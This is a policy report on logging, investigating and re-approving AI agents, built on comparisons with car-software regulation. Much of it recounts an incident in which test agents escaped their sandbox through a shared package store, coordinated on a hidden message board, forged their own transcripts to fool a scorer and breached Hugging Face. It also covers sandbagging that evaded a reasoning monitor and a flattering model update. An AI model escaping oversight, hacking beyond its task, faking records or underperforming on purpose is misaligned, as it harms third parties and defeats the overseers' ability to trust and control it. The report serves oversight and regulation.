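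Suppose an office agent pays a supplier's invoice into a thief's bank account. The record shows that an employee asked it at 09:02 to pay the month's invoices. At 09:14 the agent opened an email announcing new bank details for the supplier. At 09:15 the agent asked for approval. The employee approved six seconds later, and the payment went out.

The employee approved the payment, but six seconds is hardly enough time to check a bank account number. To judge the approval, an investigator would need to know what the employee saw, so the record should include the text of the request. The investigator would also have more than two parties to consider. The thief wrote the email, the employer let the agent pay new accounts, another company may have built the product, and the model's developer may have known that the model tends to act on such emails.

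The agent's record would also grow much faster. An agent making 300 tool calls an hour would fill a 2,500-entry recorder in just over eight hours. Storage is cheap, so the volume itself is a small problem. Finding the entries that matter is much harder, as investigators discovered after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the records of the Hugging Face attack could show

The July 2026 attack grew out of tests on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages.

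OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a timeline that gives events to the minute. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. At 04:38 on 11 July they got a Hugging Face server to reveal its configuration, and at 16:07 they ran a command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours after they began running code there, they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

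The records also helped explain why the agents had looked for a way out. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Agents with tasks they couldn't solve looked for ways to cheat, and the board helped them find one another.

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had reasoned and done.

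These transcripts had approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct those, and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. A car would not meet Regulation No. 157 if its recorder stored only the start and end times of each journey.

To check how complete the data was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is enough to describe how the attack developed, but the missing activity could matter if a court had to decide what one agent did.

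The agents also tampered with their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved tasks, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

According to OpenAI's report, none of the tampering attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR read. In any case, software that the agent can't access should write the record. A car's recorder needs protection from an owner who wants to hide something, but not from the driving system.

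METR had similar doubts about the message board. It thinks agents probably didn't alter the messages, but it can't rule this out because the agents had gained administrator access to the servers by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy METR used on 20 July.

### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If the average was only two million, at about three-quarters of a word per token, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish them.

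METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using free computing credit from OpenAI that it estimates was worth $400,000. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. One reviewing agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In a third case, an agent in the attack had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by its AI reviewers but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

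With a thin log like the one in the table, an investigator could search for every payment, password or new outside connection, then read the full transcript only around those entries. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, and they may miss behavior nobody anticipated. The agents hid their messages in folder names, so a log of tool calls might have listed thousands of requests to Artifactory as routine package downloads.

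The two reports also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. These aims overlap, and which was stronger makes little difference to Hugging Face. It matters more for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were mainly studying the scorer.

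### Two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't connected them with the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

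On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about a different intrusion, into its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own records. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

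A car involved in a crash has a number plate, but the agents had no identifier showing Hugging Face whose they were. A regulator could require developers to attach an identifier to every request an agent sends to the internet, and to keep a contact point that can look up whose it is. This would help with ordinary accidents, but it would have helped less here because the agents sent some requests through other companies' services, which might have removed the identifier.

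OpenAI had also had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that it missed or didn't act on. OpenAI's own report gives the details:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the team on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
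- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The incident response leaders didn't learn about the message board at that stage, or didn't see why it mattered. More detailed records would probably have made little difference, because staff had found enough to justify stopping the tests and nobody stopped them.

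OpenAI has since set rules for handling alerts. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so a new kind of misbehaviour would test it better.

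### What a log leaves out

Even a complete and honest log would have gaps.

Privacy limits how much of a log anyone can keep. A car's recorder doesn't need to store where the driver was going or why, but an agent that handles email may process medical letters, salaries and messages from people who never agreed to its involvement. A developer could keep the thin log for years and delete the full content after, say, 30 days unless somebody reports a problem. The thin log could include a hash of each document, a short code calculated from its contents. If the document still exists elsewhere, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent read. But if a fault is discovered after 30 days and the document no longer exists, the investigator can't recover its contents from the hash.

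Some harms never appear in the log. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a medicine and that person falls ill a month later, the log contains only an ordinary conversation. The developer finds out only if a patient or doctor makes the connection. Medicines regulators deal with the same problem by collecting reports of suspected side effects, which doctors can send in without proving the cause. An AI authority could collect similar reports. Most individual reports would prove little, but 200 about the same drug and the same chatbot would be worth investigating.

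Models that people run on their own computers are harder to monitor. A Level 3 system won't switch on unless its recorder is working. A developer could build a similar rule into a model with published weights, but a user could remove it. The developer might never hear about an incident, and a criminal would have no reason to keep a log. Investigators would have to rely on records from banks, websites and other places where the model acted. Those records may show what an attacker did but not whose model it was, as with Hugging Face's 17,000 events.

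A log of actions also doesn't explain them. The chain of thought seems to fill this gap, and it was very informative in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that the models reasoned explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks.

But OpenAI's sandbagging test of GPT-6 Astra was less encouraging, since a monitor reading the model's reasoning missed most of the answers the model got wrong on purpose. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong, though incriminating reasoning is still useful evidence. Investigators should treat the chain of thought like a driver's statement after a crash and check it against the tool calls. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After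 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator could then repeat a task many times, changing one instruction at a time, to find out what made the agent misbehave.

### Three sets of deadlines

The EU, California and New York all have rules requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. In the EU, the AI Act requires this of developers of the most capable models. The deadlines are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, but developers who haven't signed the code must still report. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

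| Rules | What a developer reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and some dangerous deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
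| RAISE Act | Incidents defined in much the same way as California's | 72 hours |

The EU code covers the widest range of harms. It also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. This schedule suits AI incidents, since a developer may know within two days that something went wrong but need weeks to find out why.

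The Hugging Face attack seems to fit the code's category of cybersecurity breaches, though it is less clear whether the code covers the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The attack might not have counted at all under California's law. Nobody was hurt, so it wouldn't qualify as loss of control. The agents did try to deceive, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A lawyer could argue that this wasn't deception of the developer, or that it didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A law that might not cover this attack would miss many of the cases regulators could learn from. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

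All three deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and announced this the next day, well within all three. But the agents had first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier, and had been getting onto the internet without permission since May.

An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had a longer delay. It happened in June, was discovered in August and led to a notice in September. Going by the months alone, discovery took at least 32 days and the notice followed one to 60 days later, so the people affected went at least two months without a warning. A developer that deleted the full content of its logs after 30 days would have lost the content from the incident before anyone knew to look for it.

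Deadlines that start at discovery also give developers little reason to look for incidents, because a developer that finds none has nothing to report. Counting from the event would be unfair, since developers can't report what they don't know about. A regulator could instead require developers to publish how long each incident went undetected, and could test their monitoring by staging harmless incidents without warning. If a developer took five weeks to notice a staged breach, the regulator would have good reason to doubt its claim that no real breaches had occurred.

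## When an update needs a new approval

A fault report should lead to a correction, which changes the product that the authority examined. After enough changes, the old test results describe a product that nobody uses any more. Car regulators have a procedure for deciding when an approval no longer covers the cars on the road. An AI regulator would need one too, and would have to use it much more often.

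### How a car's software keeps its approval

An approval under Regulation No. 157 covers a vehicle type, meaning every car that shares the features and design that matter to the system's performance. Manufacturers are used to keeping hardware the same across a type, but software is harder to keep the same because they can replace it wirelessly years after the sale.

Each type therefore has a software identification number, which the manufacturer defines and which represents all the software relevant to the approval. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), the manufacturer keeps a register of the versions behind each number, with hashes or similar codes that reveal any alteration. The number must change only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different software, and an inspector who wants the exact versions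 may have to consult the register. UNECE's *UN R156*, a working paper on a revision of the regulation, proposes dropping a requirement to declare software versions again at each update, because manufacturers would already declare them elsewhere.

An approval authority could not examine every update itself, so it audits the manufacturer's process for making updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that this approach is very different from conventional vehicle rules, since the agency's staff assess a management system and interview the people involved. The European Union has added Regulation No. 156 to its requirements for approving a whole vehicle.

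For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the approved systems it may affect and whether the company asked for approval. It also has to consider whether the update adds a function and whether the earlier test results still cover the car.

The manufacturer first decides whether to report an update to the authority. Regulation No. 157 requires it to report every modification to the type, but Regulation No. 156 is written on the assumption that it will choose not to report some updates. The authority must periodically check those choices, and may do so by sampling. A company in a hurry has a reason to call an update minor, and the sampling is the main protection against this.

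The authority can also check at any time that production still matches the approved type, and normally does so every two years. If production doesn't match, the authority may withdraw the approval. Countries seem to trust one another's approvals more than one another's audits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations at a UN session in September 2025 opposed automatic mutual recognition of management system certificates.

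Cars also depart from their approved type as they age. IAMTS and CITA, two associations of testing and inspection bodies, argue in *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023) that automated systems are sensitive to the condition of their sensors and need checks throughout their lives. The associations' members stand to gain from more inspections, but misaligned cameras are a real problem. Holding a type constant is easier for AI in this one respect, because a model's weights don't wear out and a developer can confirm with a hash that two copies are identical.

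### One retrained network

Suppose a Level 3 car issues late transition demands at roadworks because it misreads temporary lane markings. The manufacturer retrains the network that recognises markings with 50,000 extra pictures of roadworks.

It first compares the update with its approval documents. The diagram of the software is the same as before, and so is the declared top speed. A manufacturer that looked only at the documents might conclude that nothing relevant had changed. But the technical service tested the old network, and retraining can alter how a network handles situations that have nothing to do with roadworks. The test results may no longer cover the car, so the manufacturer notifies the authority, which has three options:

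- It can issue a revision if the details in the information documents have changed but the modification is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects. The authority then reissues the affected pages.
- It can grant an extension if the change needs further inspections or tests, if information on the approval form has changed, or if the manufacturer wants approval under a newer version of the rules.
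- It can decide, in consultation with the manufacturer, that the change needs a new approval.

The regulation sets no figure for how different a car must be before it needs a new approval. (It also says that a revision is possible only if the foot controls still meet the requirements, which looks like a leftover from a rule about pedals.)

The retrained network would probably need an extension. The technical service might repeat the lane-keeping tests and drive through some roadworks, but would have no reason to test the seat-belt sensor again. If the manufacturer had only reworded its description of a warning, a revision would be enough. If it had used the same update to add automatic lane changes, the authority might well require a new approval, because the car would then have to detect traffic approaching from behind in the next lane.

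Once the authority has granted the extension, the manufacturer changes the software number. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that national registration law must also allow updates that affect the approval of cars already registered. The owner must be able to find out what the update changes before it installs. If a wireless installation fails, the car has to restore the earlier software or go into a safe state.

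A manufacturer can keep getting extensions under an older version of Regulation No. 157, so a car approved in 2021 can receive updates without meeting every rule written since. This is fair to owners, who can't easily add a sensor to a car they have already bought. It would be a poor rule for a hosted AI model, because attackers learn new methods every month. An extension for a model should require passing the current tests.

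### Systems that learn after approval

A manufacturer that uses continuously learning algorithms must document how those algorithms process data. That requirement is light on its own, but the rules on vehicle types would place tighter limits on a car that uses them.

If 10,000 cars each adjusted their lane recognition from their own journeys, after a month there would be 10,000 different versions, and the technical service would have tested none of them. The manufacturer can avoid this by collecting recordings from the cars, training one new version centrally and sending it out as an ordinary update. Lujan Tutusaus and Hidalgo (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems_Homologations Perspective*, still consider static approval methods increasingly inadequate for AI-driven vehicles. They name continuous learning as one of the main challenges, and leave certification for adaptive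 systems to future research.

AI developers mostly work in the centralised way already. They train a model, fix its weights and release it, and the weights don't change during a conversation. But an agent can keep notes between tasks. Suppose an employee in a hurry tells an office agent not to ask about a certain supplier's invoices, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. The agent then behaves differently, although nobody has updated its software.

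An authority could approve a limit on what agents' notes can do, such as a rule that no note can override a payment permission, since it couldn't approve the contents of every agent's notes. A simple test would be to plant a note saying that approval is unnecessary and see whether the payment software still refuses an unapproved payment.

### What the type would be for an AI model

The weights are the natural candidate for an AI "type" because they are the expensive part and a regulator can identify them exactly. But the product a customer uses also includes the developer's standing instructions, the filters, the tools and the surrounding software that controls what information the model receives at each step and what it retains from earlier steps.

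The software around a model can greatly change how well it performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the material available to it as it works).

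If a regulator had set a limit of 80% on some dangerous ability and seen a gap like this one, the same model would have passed with one set of software and failed with the other. The comparison is limited because these are puzzles, and better software might add much less to a model's ability to break into a network. But hacking also involves long tasks in which a model has to keep track of what it has tried, so it would be surprising if context management made no difference there. Approving only the weights would leave open how capable the model could become with different software.

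The opposite choice is to count everything as part of the type. Rewording an instruction would then create a new type, and so would a customer connecting a different calendar. The authority would either be overwhelmed by notices or start to ignore them.

Regulation No. 157 avoids both extremes for cars by counting only features that significantly influence the system's performance. An AI regulator could do the same by splitting approval into two layers. The first would cover the model, meaning the weights and the amount of computing power the developer lets it use on a task. Examiners would test it for severe dangers with the filters off and with the best surrounding software they could get. The second would cover the product, meaning the instructions, filters, tools and permissions around an approved model. A hospital's letter tool and an office agent could share one model approval but need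 separate product approvals.

It would be hard to check that a hosted product still matches its approval, because a customer can't see which weights produced an answer. An authority could pose as an ordinary customer and send a fixed set of requests at random times. If the approved version refuses 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests, repeat tests of that version would normally give results between about 93.6% and 96.4%, so a result of 90% would be good evidence that something had changed. Inspections every two years would be far too infrequent, but the authority could run this test every week.

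### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the leading AI model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in the lead for about seven weeks.

Cars change much more slowly than AI models. Mercedes got its extension to 95 km/h about 23 months after the UN rules began allowing that speed. Most of that time probably went into engineering rather than examination, though the dates don't separate the two. Even so, at the pace Epoch found, about 14 AI models would have taken the lead in those 23 months.

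A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of a seven-week lead. A 60-day review, the longest the American AI Security Act would allow, would outlast the lead entirely. Developers could fairly complain that an approved model would be out of date on the day it went on sale.

The complaint is weaker if every developer faces the same delay. Each model would arrive 30 days later, but the order of release and the number of releases per year could stay the same. The delay would do more harm if foreign rivals or published models did not face it, or if a safety correction had to wait in the same queue as a new model.

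Epoch's count is also an imperfect measure of an authority's workload. It covers several developers, so no single company replaced its model every seven weeks. It leaves out models that never took the lead, some of which would still need a review, and it doesn't count the much more frequent changes to filters, instructions and tools. Those smaller changes would probably make up most of the notices, and an authority could not keep up if it examined each one by hand.

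### Change plans approved in advance

American medical-device law partly settles when an update needs a new approval. A change in the law at the end of 2022 gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

In the agency's guidance for AI devices, the plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it expects to make, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every six months on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol might allow a new version to be released only if it finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs in 2,000 images kept back from training, and does as well in every age group. If the maker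 later wants the program to look for tumours, the plan doesn't cover that, because it is a new use.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems in high-risk uses. Changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

Such plans would suit the products that Khlaaf wants to certify, because each has a stated use to stay within. They are harder to write for a general-purpose model. The X-ray plan only has to ensure that the program hasn't got worse at its job. A plan for a general-purpose model would also have to ensure that the model hadn't got better at something dangerous, including things its developer never meant to teach it, so it would need upper limits on some scores as well as lower limits on others.

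The plan should also compare each version with the one the authority first examined, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed across updates.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. Suppose every update has to pass 40 tests, and a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck. If the tests are independent, about 87% of harmless updates will fail at least one. Developers and examiners would soon treat failures as routine, which is dangerous. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the 87% to about 4%, but each test would then need many more trials to detect small but real changes.

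The EU uses a simpler rule for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The Commission treats later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so the developer has to keep its safety work up to date but doesn't have to start again.

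A company can calculate this threshold without running any tests, which is an advantage, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Weakening a model's refusals may take only a small set of examples and far less than a third of the original computing power. Under this rule, a modification can therefore make a model much more dangerous without making anyone the provider of a new one.

### Four changes to an AI system

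The word "substantial" in the American bills could cover almost any modification. The scheme below and the two-layer type it relies on are this report's own proposals. The scheme's three levels come from the car rules. A notice corresponds to a revision and a retest to an extension, and the third level is a new approval in both.

| Change | Normal treatment | When it would need a new approval |
|---|---|---|
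| The developer fixes a safeguard | Notice on the same day, with a retest afterwards | The fix removes a safeguard that the approval relied on |
| The developer trains the model further | Retest before release | A dangerous ability crosses a threshold, or the model gains a new kind of output |
| The developer adds a tool | Notice if the tool can't change anything or reach new material, otherwise a retest | The tool takes the product outside its operating domain |
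| A customer fine-tunes the model | Automatic retest by the company that hosts it | The customer removes safeguards or offers the result to the public for any use |

The safeguard fix is the one change that shouldn't wait for review. If users have found a wording that gets past a filter, each day of delay gives them another day to use it. But a hasty fix could block every mention of poison and cut off a hospital's toxicology department. The developer should therefore be allowed to install the fix at once, but should keep the old version ready to restore and complete the standard tests within, say, a week. A change that loosens a filter is less urgent and can wait for its tests, even if the developer calls it a correction.

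Further training is the closest parallel to the retrained lane network. It is also the update after which a developer would find it hardest to argue that old results still hold, since Ullrich and colleagues found that further training makes earlier validation obsolete. The retest should cover all the severe dangers, including those unrelated to the training. A developer that trained its model to write better code should expect questions about hacking, but a rise in the model's biology scores would also be worth investigating.

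Most of the risk from a new tool depends on what it can reach. A calculator changes nothing outside the conversation. A web browser that only reads pages deserves a retest because strangers write those pages and can plant instructions in them. Access to a company's payment system makes new kinds of harm possible. In each case, the approval of the underlying model can remain valid, and only the product needs another review.

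Customers' fine-tuning would account for more updates than any other category. If 10,000 customers each train their own version, no authority could examine them all, but the company hosting them can run the same automatic tests on each version and refuse to switch on any that fail. The tests would more easily catch a version that no longer refuses harmful requests than one with a subtle bias against some of a bank's applicants. The bank would have to look for that bias itself, because it knows what the system is for.

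People will disagree about cases in between, and developers will make most of the first decisions, as carmakers do. Asking whether the earlier test results still cover the product, as Regulation No. 156 does, would settle many of these disagreements. An AI authority could also check developers' decisions more easily than a technical service can check a carmaker's, which takes a car, a track and a day. With access to the old and new versions, the authority could rerun many of its tests overnight, so it could check far more than a sample of the unreported changes.

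### When nobody can recall the copies

When an authority withdraws a car's approval, the manufacturer can no longer sell cars under it. Cars already on the road need a recall, but each has a registered owner to write to.

Nobody keeps a list of who has downloaded a model's weights. If the authority withdrew its approval, hospitals, banks and companies that rent out computing power would probably stop using the model, because they have something to lose. Withdrawing approval would be worth doing if the fault was bad medical advice, but it would do very little about a model that helps people break into networks, since the people who want it for that purpose would keep their copies.

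Publishing the weights of an approved hosted model should therefore need a new approval, even if the developer hasn't changed them. The filters on the developer's servers no longer protect anything, anyone can train the refusals away, and the developer can't correct a mistake. Examiners would have to test the model as an attacker would use it, after fine-tuning and with no filters. They would also have to allow for better surrounding software that may be written later. Under the hypothetical 80% limit from earlier, an authority that expected such software to add 20 points would have to refuse publication of any model that scored above 60%. Nobody knows the right margin, and the two scores for Astra suggest that 20 points could be too little.

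Supporters of open models rightly point out that a hospital that downloads a model can keep the same version for five years, check its hash every morning, and know that it is still using the system it tested. A hospital that uses a hosted model depends on the developer to keep the old version available and to announce changes. Models with published weights are the easiest to keep identical to an approved type, which makes them attractive for narrow products whose worst failures are tolerable.

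### The case for correcting hosted models later

Opponents of requiring approval for updates can reply that hosted AI doesn't need it, because a developer can correct a hosted model for every user at once, as quickly as it can withdraw the model.

Withdrawing a faulty update has worked in practice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, on 28 April, which is faster than a typical car recall.

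The same case shows why speed isn't enough. Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests and its trials with a small group of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery. A change plan approved in advance might also have let the update through, unless it gave weight to the testers' concerns. Because OpenAI could change every copy at once, the update also reached a very large number of people within days.

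A developer can keep most of the benefit and reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a day and an update causes serious harm in one conversation in a million. A full release would cause about 1,000 cases on the first day, compared with about 10 if the update were released to 1% of conversations. If one case in 10 leads to a report, the developer should expect one report on the first day of the 1% release, with a 37% chance of getting none. Over a week at 1%, it should expect seven reports, and the chance of getting none falls below 0.1%.

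Staged release works for harms that are fairly common and noticeable. A slow effect on users' health wouldn't appear in a week, and a model that helped one person prepare an attack might produce no report until the attack. Fast correction does little against those dangers, so the retest has to come before the update. A sensible rule would let developers correct known faults immediately and release ordinary improvements in stages. It would hold back any update that could plausibly raise one of the severe abilities until someone outside the company had seen the retest results.
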